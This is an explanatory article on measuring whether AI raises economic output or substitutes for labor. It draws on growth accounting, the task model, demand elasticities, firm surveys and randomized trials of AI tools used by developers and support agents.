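# Measuring whether AI raises output or merely substitutes for labor

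## What does it mean for AI to raise output or to replace labor?

A business can use artificial intelligence (AI) to produce more with the same workers or to produce the same amount with fewer. Both uses raise output per worker, the statistic economists most often use to judge whether a technology is producing economic gains. Economists therefore can't tell from a rise in output per worker alone whether the economy is making more goods and services or making the same quantity with fewer people. Forecasts of growth and employment depend on which is happening. Economists look for the answer in company surveys, experiments, payroll records and national accounts.

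### Two firms with the same productivity gain

Suppose two hypothetical firms each employ 100 workers and make 100 units a month. After adopting AI, one makes 120 units with the same workers, while the other still makes 100 units but needs only about 83 workers. Monthly output per worker rises 20% at both firms, from 1 unit to 1.2.

The reason lies in a simple identity:

growth in labor productivity = growth in output − growth in hours worked

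This is approximate for ordinary percentages but exact for changes in logarithms, which economists multiply by 100 and call log points. The growing firm's output rises by 18.2 log points with no change in hours, while the shrinking firm's hours fall by 18.2 log points with no change in output. Subtracting the change in hours from the change in output therefore gives 18.2 log points at both firms.

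Expansion means using AI to produce more real output with the same amount of labor or more. Replacement means using AI to produce the same real output with less labor. Many firms will do some of each. For example, a firm that goes from 100 units and 100 workers to 110 units and about 92 workers raises its output per worker by about 20%.

Both definitions compare a firm with what it would have done without AI, and last year's figures are often a poor guide to that. Suppose a firm makes 100 units with 100 people, its market grows by 10%, and AI lets it meet the extra demand without hiring anyone. Output rises and nobody loses a job, but AI has still replaced labor, because without it the firm would have made the same 110 units with 110 people.

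*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of the identity. It reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the effects they expected AI to have on their own firms over the next three years. On average, they expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7%. Yotzov and colleagues calculate that this implies about 0.8% more output, so slightly more than half of the expected productivity gain is expansion. The mix varies considerably by country. American executives expected productivity to rise by 2.3% and employment to fall by 1.2%, implying roughly 1.1% more output, while British executives expected changes of 1.9% and 1.4%, implying about 0.5%. The American output gain is therefore about twice the British one, although the productivity forecasts are fairly close. The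 decimals deserve some caution because executives chose among five broad bands, and the researchers assigned a number to each. British firms that expected cuts expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, so counts of layoffs would miss most of it.

### What counts as output and as labor

Output in the identity means real output, which is the quantity of goods and services after removing changes in price. Without this adjustment, falling prices can hide a productivity gain. Suppose competition forces both firms to cut their price in line with the labor they save, from $1.00 a unit to about 83 cents. The growing firm now sells 120 units for $100, the same as before, and the shrinking firm takes in $83 with 83 workers. Sales per worker are still $1 at both firms, so anyone looking only at that figure would conclude that AI had no effect. Statisticians correct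 for this by dividing sales by a price index, where a good one exists.

*Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, gives the official American definitions of output. For large parts of the economy, the agency uses value added, which is the value of what businesses sell minus the energy, materials and services they buy to make it. Value added across all industries sums to gross domestic product (GDP). For manufacturing and for detailed industries, the agency uses sectoral output, which subtracts only what firms buy from others in the same industry.

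The choice of measure matters for AI because many firms rent it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American financial executives and found that subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at firms with 500 or more workers. If the shrinking firm pays 5 units of output for an AI subscription and buys nothing else from outside, its value added falls from 100 to 95, and value added per worker rises by 14% instead of 20%.

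Labor means hours worked where the data allow, and the number of workers otherwise. If the shrinking firm kept all 100 people and cut the working week from 40 hours to about 33, headcount would not change, but the replacement of labor would be just as large.

### Why total factor productivity does not separate the two firms

Labor productivity can rise simply because workers have more equipment. Economists therefore also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. The usual starting point is a production function, an equation that links inputs to output:

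Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is real output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is hours worked, and A is TFP. The exponent α is capital's share of income, for which 0.3 is a common value. Dividing both sides by L and taking growth rates gives the growth-accounting formula:

growth of Y/L = growth of A + α × growth of K/L

Capital deepening is an increase in K/L, capital per hour worked. Official figures add a term for labor composition, because an hour of work from an experienced or highly educated worker tends to contribute more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) shows the whole calculation for American private business outside farming. Output grew by 2.6% in 2025 and hours by 0.4%, so labor productivity grew by 2.2%. Of that, TFP contributed 0.8 percentage points, capital deepening 0.9 and labor composition 0.4, with the small remainder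 due to rounding. These figures combine all causes of growth, including AI.

TFP is the more refined measure, but it does not distinguish expansion from replacement either. The comparison below uses the same two firms, with α set to 0.3 and all growth in log points.

| | Growing firm | Shrinking firm |
|---|---|---|
| Units made | 100 → 120 | 100 → 100 |
| Workers | 100 → 100 | 100 → 83 |
| Growth of output | 18.2 | 0 |
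| Growth of hours | 0 | −18.2 |
| Growth of labor productivity | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Growth of TFP if capital per worker stays the same | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Growth of TFP if capital per worker rises by 20% | 12.8 | 12.8 |

The match occurs because dividing both sides of the production function by hours gives Y/L = A × (K/L)^α, which does not depend on the firm's size. Any combination of TFP growth and capital deepening could therefore occur in a firm that grew or one that shrank.

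Capital deepening, a rise in capital per worker, doesn't by itself distinguish the two cases either. The growing firm raises capital per worker by buying equipment, but the shrinking firm reaches the same ratio by keeping its desks and machines after 17 people leave. Capital deepening also seems to explain little of the gain so far at the typical firm. Baslandze and colleagues attribute about 15% of the labor productivity gains from AI to it. The rest is a residual, and because they had to use revenue rather than value added, it combines efficiency with prices and with changes in what firms buy from outside.

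Autor and Salomons (2018) faced the same limit in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, which uses four decades of industry data. They chose TFP because every kind of technical progress eventually raises it, but they acknowledge that a change in TFP does not show whether workers became more effective or machines took over their tasks. To find out, they had to add separate data on output, employment, earnings and the labor share, which is the part of the value of output that goes to workers as pay.

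### Complementary use, and the trouble with "augmentation"

Many writers on AI instead distinguish tools that "automate" work from tools that "augment" workers. These terms describe how a technology is used, and neither use guarantees a particular result, whether expansion or replacement.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) sorts technologies into five types and illustrates most of them with an electrician's work. An electric cable stripper makes electricians faster at a task they already do. A lighter, faster stripper improves the machine. A robot that installs cable takes over the task, while fiber optics creates new tasks. The fifth type lets less expert workers do what once required an expert. All five raise labor productivity, but the labor share falls with the robot, rises with the new tasks, and hardly changes with either cable stripper.

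The word "augmentation" is confusing because it already has a meaning in growth theory, where labor-augmenting technology multiplies the effective amount of labor in the production function, so that L becomes B × L. If B rises by 20%, about 83 workers can do what 100 did before, and the firm may respond by making more or by employing fewer people. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore warn that labor-augmenting technology need not raise either the demand for labor or pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payroll records, dropped the word for this reason. Earlier versions followed an index in which the AI company Anthropic labels conversations with its model Claude as "automative" or "augmentative". The 2026 version instead refers to "complementary usage", meaning AI use that makes a worker's own contribution more valuable, regardless of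 how many workers a firm will want.

The number of workers a firm needs depends heavily on its customers, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note. Suppose a firm has 100 workers making 100 units, and labor is its only cost. Each worker then becomes 20% more productive, and the firm passes the whole saving on in its price. If customers buy no more at the lower price, the firm needs only 83 workers. If sales rise in inverse proportion to the price, an elasticity of demand of 1, it sells 120 units and still needs 100 workers. With an elasticity of 2, it sells 144 units and needs 120 workers. In general, employment is multiplied by 1.2^(ε−1), where ε is the elasticity.

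Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, that higher productivity must mean fewer workers only if output stays fixed. Output is unlikely to stay fixed when costs fall, because even a monopolist normally gains by cutting its price. New products also add demand. These effects don't guarantee that employment rises, but they do mean that doubling productivity should not halve the number of jobs.

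### From the task to the whole economy

Whether AI has replaced labor also depends on where one looks. Consider a call center where AI takes over the written summary after each call. At the level of the task this is replacement, since the human minutes it requires fall almost to zero. At the level of the worker it may be expansion, if the agent spends those minutes on more calls. If no more calls are coming in, the firm needs fewer agents, and replacement reappears at the level of the firm. (How AI can take over some tasks while total output rises is the subject of the task model, a branch of theory that treats jobs as bundles of tasks.)

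Replacing workers at one firm can raise total output if those workers find jobs elsewhere. If the shrinking firm described earlier had started out as the entire economy, the effect on output would depend on what its 17 departing workers did next. If they found work worth as much as their old work, total output would rise from 100 to about 117, with all 100 people employed. If their new jobs were worth half as much, output would reach about 108, and if they found no work, it would stay at 100. Labor productivity would be highest in the last case, even though total output would be lowest. Output per worker would rise by 20% if the 17 stayed idle, but by only about 17% if they all found work worth as much as before. A high national productivity figure therefore doesn't prove that people are getting more goods and services.

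History gives some support to the optimistic version. Autor and Salomons studied 28 industries in 19 developed countries between 1970 and 2007. Industries with faster TFP growth tended to lose employment relative to the others, but total employment grew in every country. They estimate that job gains in industries that bought from the innovating ones, together with higher demand from rising incomes, more than made up for the losses. The labor share did not recover in the same way. The study is evidence that job losses in one industry can lead to gains elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that this will happen with generative AI, because the data end well before that technology and TFP combines the effects of all technologies.

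AI's effect on total employment could depend on how fast it raises productivity. General purpose technologies are technologies, such as electricity, that spread across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Past ones added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two, and Syverson judges in his Economic Innovation Group paper that the economy easily absorbed their effects on total employment. He is less sure that it could absorb increases of 5 to 10 points a year.

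Results from firm surveys may not hold for an industry or the whole economy. The 0.7% fall in employment that executives expect comes to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. But Yotzov and colleagues point out that their samples leave out firms that do not exist yet, and that they did not ask executives to predict the jobs that higher real incomes would create. Firm surveys can also overstate gains in output, because a firm that expands by taking customers from its rivals may add nothing to the output of its industry.

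Two further problems affect measured output at every level. First, some investment pays off late. If the growing firm assigns ten people to redesign its procedures around AI, their hours count as labor immediately, but the improved procedures, unlike a new office building, usually do not count as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Second, statistics do not record some output at all. Statisticians estimate government output, for example, mainly from what government pays its workers, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves general government out of its main productivity figures. GDP still includes it, so a public office that used AI to handle the same number of cases with 17 fewer people could show up in GDP as a fall in output.

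## How can AI replace workers in some tasks and still raise total output?

A job usually consists of many tasks. When AI takes over some of them at a lower cost, the product becomes cheaper and customers buy more of it, which adds work in the tasks that people still do. Total output can therefore rise even as AI replaces people in some tasks. How workers fare depends mostly on how large the saving is and how customers respond to it, and in the longer run on whether new tasks for people appear. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo combined these forces in the task model, which they developed in papers from 2018 on.

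### Production as a set of tasks

The model places all the tasks that go into production on a line from N − 1 to N, which always has a length of 1. The tasks that suit machines best are at the low end, and those that suit people best are at the high end. Either a machine or a person can do the tasks up to a point I, and only a person can do those beyond it.

Firms give each task below I to whichever is cheaper. Let W be the hourly wage and R the hourly cost of a machine, and let γL and γK be the amount of the task that a person and a machine complete in an hour. The machine gets the task when

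R/γK < W/γL

In the simplest version, firms spend the same amount on every task and machines do everything up to I. The labor share is then N − I, the length of the line that people still hold. If machines do 40% of the tasks, workers receive 60% of the income. With L as hours worked and Y as output, total pay is

W × L = (N − I) × Y

In log points, growth in total pay therefore equals growth in output plus growth in the labor share.

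When AI becomes able to do more tasks, I moves up the line. People do fewer tasks, so the labor share falls (the displacement effect). But machines do the tasks they take over more cheaply, so output rises (the productivity effect). New tasks for people counteract displacement. They enter at the human end of the line while obsolete tasks drop off the other end, which raises N and, with it, the labor share.

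In an ordinary production function, machines replace labor only gradually, which makes a rapid fall in the labor share hard to explain. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that the task model can explain such a fall. They give the example of the American telephone company AT&T, which introduced mechanical switching city by city between 1920 and 1940. Employment of local operators fell by 50% to 80% within a decade of the change.

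### How much cheaper the machine has to be

The model also shows how large the productivity effect must be to outweigh displacement. Suppose the number of workers and machines in the economy is fixed, and machines take over a small extra slice of the line. Then

change in output ≈ slice × ln(human cost ÷ machine cost)

change in wage ≈ slice × [ln(human cost ÷ machine cost) − 1 ÷ labor share]

In an example where AI takes over 1% of all tasks and the labor share is 60%, output rises by 0.7% and the wage falls by 1.0% if the machine does the work at half the human cost. If the machine costs 95% as much as a person, output rises by only 0.05% and the wage falls by 1.6%. The wage rises only if the machine costs less than about 19% as much as a person. AI can therefore raise total output while lowering wages over a wide range of costs.

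This result depends on the fixed supply of machines. If firms can keep adding machines at an unchanged price, machine owners earn no more per machine, and competition passes the saving on to workers through cheaper goods. In the half-cost example, the wage then rises by about 1.2%, although the labor share still falls. The calculation treats workers as interchangeable and assumes that they all find jobs. These simplifications are reasonable for the very long run, but not for the period just after workers lose their jobs, such as when a telephone exchange closes and its operators have to find other work.

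### So-so automation and Hulten's theorem

A hypothetical firm makes 100 units with 100 workers, and its only cost is their pay, which totals $100. AI takes over tasks that make up 10% of costs, the work of ten people. If AI does those tasks 5% more cheaply, their cost falls from $10 to $9.50 and total costs fall by 0.5%. If it does them 50% more cheaply, their cost falls to $5 and total costs fall by 5%. AI displaces the same amount of labor in both cases, but the savings are ten times larger in the second.

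Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first case so-so automation. The AI is just good enough for the firm to adopt it. It removes as much work as an excellent system would but adds almost nothing to output. Labor's share of the firm's costs falls slightly further with the mediocre system (to 90.5%) than with the excellent one (to 94.7%), so a large drop in the labor share does not indicate a large gain in output.

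The same multiplication works for a whole economy. According to Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten,

economy-wide TFP gain = cost share of the affected tasks × average cost saving

Acemoglu (2025) uses a version of it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* to forecast AI's effect on GDP over ten years. The equation is useful because both numbers on its right-hand side can come from studies of individual tasks, without modeling everything else.

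The formula holds only under strong assumptions. Markets must be competitive enough for prices to reflect costs. The saving must be net of what the AI costs. The total amounts of labor and capital must stay the same, which means the ten people whose work AI took over find equally productive work elsewhere. If they stay idle, GDP rises by less than TFP, and if firms respond by investing in more machines, GDP rises by more.

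The change must also be small for the formula to be accurate. With a 50% saving, the firm above cuts its costs by 5% if it needs every task in fixed proportions. If it can instead use more of the cheaper tasks, keeping them at 10% of its spending, costs fall by 6.7%. With a 5% saving, the two results are almost identical. A more serious limit is that the formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. The cost shares of current tasks can't capture the output AI adds by inventing a new drug or speeding up research in general.

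### Demand and employment

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the link between customers' response to price and an industry's employment from three short equations. Let A be output per worker, so that output is A × L. Labor is the only input, and competition keeps the price equal to labor cost:

p = w/A

Customers buy D(p) at that price, so the industry needs

L = D(p)/A

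When A rises, each unit takes less labor, but its price also falls, which raises sales. If ε is the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%) and the wage stays the same, output changes by the factor A^ε. Dividing by A shows that employment changes by the factor A^(ε−1), the formula behind the earlier examples, so it grows only if ε is above 1.

If productivity rises by 20% and the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5, output rises by 9.5% and employment falls by 8.7%. If ε is 1.5, output rises by 31% and employment rises by 9.5%.

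Bessen uses the condition to explain why productivity growth in American manufacturing first came with rising employment and later with job losses. Labor productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labor. Productivity and employment also grew together for decades in steel and cars. Later, employment fell while productivity kept rising. The number of production workers fell from over 500,000 in 1958 to 100,000 in 2011 in steel, and from over 300,000 to 16,000 in woven textiles. Trade caused part of these losses.

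His explanation is that people first buy a product for its most valuable uses. When cloth is expensive, many people own only one set of clothes, so a lower price leads them to buy much more. Once cloth is cheap enough for full wardrobes and curtains, another price cut increases sales only a little. The price elasticity of demand therefore starts above 1 and falls below it as the price drops. Rising incomes alone fit the record less well, because each industry began growing rapidly after a specific invention, such as the power loom in 1814 or Ford's assembly line in 1913.

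Past elasticities are therefore a poor guide to AI's effect on an industry already close to saturation. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) concludes that some industries will grow and others decline, and that workers will find it difficult to move between them. Syverson notes in his Economic Innovation Group paper that industries with slow productivity growth can absorb workers from industries with fast productivity growth, as manufacturing and then services did when farming needed fewer workers.

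Bessen's formula suits a tool that makes workers faster. When AI takes over whole tasks for a fee, the price falls by less than the amount of labor in each unit. If s is the cost share of those tasks and c is the saving on them, employment changes by the factor

(1 − s) × (1 − s × c)^(−ε)

This reduces to Bessen's result when the AI is free (c = 1). In the example with s = 10%, a saving of 50% keeps all 100 workers employed only if the elasticity is about 2.1. With a saving of 5%, the elasticity must be 21. A single firm might face an elasticity that high because it can take customers from its rivals, but a whole industry almost certainly wouldn't. So-so automation is therefore very likely to reduce employment where firms adopt it, even when demand is quite responsive to price.

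### When AI takes over part of a job

Like the call center agents in the earlier example, workers who lose one task can spend the freed time on others. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, using American data for 2010 to 2023. They used résumés to find the employees who build AI applications at each firm and a language model to identify what those applications do. They then matched the applications to the tasks of the firm's other occupations.

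AI seems to substitute for people in individual tasks. When a firm's exposure to AI in a task was one standard deviation higher, its job postings were 2% less likely to list the related skills. The effect on an occupation depended on how the exposure was spread across its tasks. A customer service chatbot affects most of a service agent's tasks, whereas software that files expense reports removes one task and leaves more time for the others. A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. A one-standard-deviation rise in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5%.

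To isolate the effect of AI adoption, Hampole and colleagues used the fact that firms recruit from particular universities. When those universities began producing more AI graduates, a firm could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. Within firms, the most exposed occupations lost about 3% of employment relative to the least exposed. Growth at the firms that adopted AI slightly more than offset this loss, so these occupations ended with a slightly larger share of all jobs. Food preparation workers, who have little exposure to AI, lost share because their employers adopted less of it and grew more slowly. A shrinking occupation is therefore weak evidence that AI has taken over its tasks.

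This study comes closest to directly testing the task model for AI, but it mostly predates generative AI. It also omits firms that buy AI from outside, which now account for much of AI use. A general chatbot can help with most of an office worker's tasks, and the study's reasoning implies that such broad exposure is worse for employment than narrow exposure.

### New tasks for people

The American labor share has both risen and fallen over the decades, and the variety of jobs has grown. Automation alone can't explain either fact in the task model, because it would only lower the labor share and crowd people into an ever narrower range of work. The creation of new tasks can explain both.

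Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the two forces in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). For each American industry, they took the change in the labor share and removed what changes in wages and capital costs could explain. They counted the remaining falls as displacement and the remaining rises as reinstatement, their name for the effect of new tasks. From 1947 to 1987, displacement lowered labor demand by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%, so they nearly canceled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement lowered it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%, a net loss of roughly a tenth of labor demand over the thirty years.

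These estimates are indirect, since anything else that moves an industry's labor share, such as rising market power, can affect either one. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, looked for new work directly. The Census Bureau keeps an index of around 30,000 job titles and adds a title when enough people write it on their forms. It added "airplane designer" in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. They estimate that about 60% of employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The figure was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

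Researchers compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations to find out where new work comes from. A patent counts as augmentation if its wording resembles what an occupation produces. For example, a method of strengthening fingernails matches nail technicians. A patent counts as automation if it resembles the tasks workers perform, as a wash-and-wear coat does for laundry workers. Occupations exposed to augmentation gained new job titles, but exposure to automation brought none.

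Using earlier breakthrough inventions to isolate cause and effect, Autor and colleagues estimate that 10% more exposure to augmentation patents raised an occupation's employment by 0.36% over a decade, while 10% more exposure to automation patents lowered it by 0.42%. Total pay moved in the same directions. The losses from automation appear to have grown since 1980 while the gains from augmentation have not. This agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's decomposition, though Autor and colleagues consider their own measures too rough to settle the point. The estimates compare occupations with one another, so they can't show whether the whole economy gained jobs.

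The 60% figure is probably too high because it rests on the assumption that if a tenth of an occupation's titles are new, a tenth of its workers hold them. In their 2026 study, Autor and colleagues used the job descriptions that people wrote on census forms to count workers in new titles directly. They found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970, while the older method would have given about one in three. The error should be smaller for titles dating from the 1940s, which have had more time to gain workers.

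New work also pays slightly more than older work in the same occupation. The premium is about 4.7% for job titles introduced since 2000, 1.6% for those from 1980 to 2000, and zero for those from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think the premium reflects scarce expertise and fades as more people acquire that expertise. If so, new tasks support wages only as long as they keep appearing, and AI that learned them as quickly as people did would weaken that support.

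### The traces each case should leave

The table below shows what theory predicts for an industry that adopts AI, compared with the same industry without it. The wage predictions are the least certain, because workers who can easily change industries will keep wages close to those elsewhere.

| Case | Output | Hours | Prices | Wages | Labor share | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over tasks at nearly the same cost (so-so automation) | Almost flat | Down | Almost flat | Down | Down | Up slightly |
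| AI takes over tasks far more cheaply, and customers buy little more | Up slightly | Down | Down | Down | Down | Up |
| AI takes over tasks far more cheaply, and customers buy much more | Up strongly | Flat or up | Down | Flat or up | Down | Up |
| AI makes workers faster at tasks they keep, and customers buy little more | Up slightly | Down | Down | Flat or down | Little change | Up |
| AI makes workers faster at tasks they keep, and customers buy much more | Up strongly | Up | Down | Up | Little change | Up |
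| AI creates new tasks for people | Up | Up | Unclear, as new products have no earlier price | Up | Up | Up |

TFP rises in every row, so it can't distinguish the cases. Output and hours together show whether the industry is expanding or replacing labor, but not how. If output rises slightly and hours fall, the industry may have used AI to do some of its workers' tasks, or it may have given workers a better tool when customers wanted little more output. Only the labor share clearly distinguishes these two explanations, and it also distinguishes the three cases in which output and hours can rise together.

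Falling pay alone is also not evidence that AI is displacing workers. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) adds to the task model a type of AI that lowers the skill a task requires. More people can then do the job, so employment in an occupation can grow while its pay falls relative to others. In the paper's simulations, the occupations that gain the most jobs are often those whose relative wages fall the most.

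When competition is weak, a large saving can look like so-so automation. If the firm with the 50% saving keeps its price at $1.00 and takes the $5 as profit, its sales stay flat and its hours fall by 10%. The difference would appear in TFP, which rises by about 5% instead of 0.5%, and in profits.

The labor share has a similar weakness when firms rent their AI. Suppose the same firm passes on the full saving and still sells 100 units. It takes in $95 and pays $5 to an AI company and $90 to its workers. Its value added is $90, all of which goes to labor, as all $100 did before. The labor share in the adopting industry is therefore unchanged, and the $5 appears as income for the AI company, in another industry and possibly another country.

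## Why do workers and executives report gains that company accounts do not show?

Workers and executives mostly judge AI by how much faster it makes particular tasks, while a company's accounts record what it sells and what it spends. A faster task adds to sales only if the other steps in production keep up and customers buy the result, which can take a long time. People also tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them. Researchers have found evidence for both explanations but can't yet say how much of the gap each accounts for.

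### What the experiments measure

Experiments give the clearest evidence on individual tasks because they compare people who have an AI tool with similar people who do not. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm that introduced an assistant to suggest replies during live chats. The gradual rollout made the study close to an experiment, because agents who had the assistant could be compared with agents still waiting for it. Those with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The rollout began before the release of ChatGPT, so the assistant used a far weaker model than today's.

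*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed randomized trials from 2022 and 2023 with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Some developers received GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code as they typed. Those who used it completed about 26% more tasks, counted as pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for review. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

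Neither result shows whether the employer expanded or replaced labor. As in the earlier call center example, that depends on whether more work is waiting.

### METR's developer trials

In a 2025 trial, software developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, ran the trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they had known for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

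Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The developers' estimate afterwards implied a 25% gain in output per hour, but output per hour had fallen by about 16%.

The slowdown finding is out of date, although the lesson about perception may still hold. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new recruits 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

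METR believes the true speedup is larger, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Hours also became difficult to count, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent finished its task.

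*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the data, fits this explanation. It estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers mostly withheld tasks of that kind, the trial's average is too low.

One way around the problem is to give everyone the same task. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that adjusts an AI model, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't measure the total benefit of either model. But it suggests that estimates based on older tools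 go out of date quickly, at least for tasks with a clear measure of success.

### From a faster task to a finished product

AI can speed up work more than it raises the value of what workers produce. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR attributes the gap to people taking on extra tasks because AI has made them quick to do. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs because it now takes much less time.

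The value figures may be too high as well. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Valuable work can also get stuck at a later step. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that this happens to much of the gain in software. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, the paper estimates that three generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits (saved code changes) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, developers published moderately more new apps, but total usage did not increase.

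The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula for combining two steps shows how much this matters:

output = [½ × C^ρ + ½ × R^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here C is the amount of code, R is the amount of human work on review and release, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Both C and R start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, ρ is −3. If C then rises by 180%, to 2.8, and R stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(C × R), and the same increase in code would raise output by 67%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but with an elasticity of 0.25 they give a result close to the 30% rise in releases.

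Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, identify code review as one such bottleneck. They followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Reviews then took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of the code.

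Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant rise in the firms' finished output, measured by the number of work items that reached the live product. Their data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The items did not seem to become larger or harder either. Total employment hardly changed, and a fall of more than 2.9% is unlikely. Agents therefore produced much more code at these firms without clear signs that output grew or that workers were replaced. The bottleneck may be temporary, because the researchers expect AI to relieve such bottlenecks as it improves, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the GitHub study.

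AI can also write a lot of code that people would otherwise have written. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognize AI-written code in the work of about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6%. The share of work that AI does is therefore a poor guide to how much extra work gets done.

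Research outside software shows a similar gap between starting and finishing. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 400 social scientists received two months of access to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Six months after the start, they had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but there was no clear increase in the papers they had submitted or posted. Six months is a short time in academic publishing, and the estimate for papers ranges from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more (Faisal, *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, 2026), so papers may have increased as much as projects did.

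Some of the time AI saves never leads to more sales. Workers may need it to check the AI's answers, or they may take a longer break. They may also spend it on other duties, as Danish chatbot users mostly did, and those duties may not produce anything the firm can charge for.

AI companies may be turning more of their gains into results. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so total output must have grown by less. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure in several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of a researcher at Anthropic. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

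METR later examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

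### What executives report

In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives' average estimate was a productivity gain of 0.29% and an employment effect of about zero. The larger effects described earlier, such as the 1.4% rise in productivity and the 0.7% fall in employment, are forecasts for the next three years.

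One reason for the small effect is that people used AI for little of their working time. The executives averaged 1.5 hours a week, and American employees in a companion survey averaged 1.8. If AI doubled an employee's speed during those 1.8 hours, the employee would get only 4.5% more work done in a 40-hour week, and any bottleneck would reduce that gain.

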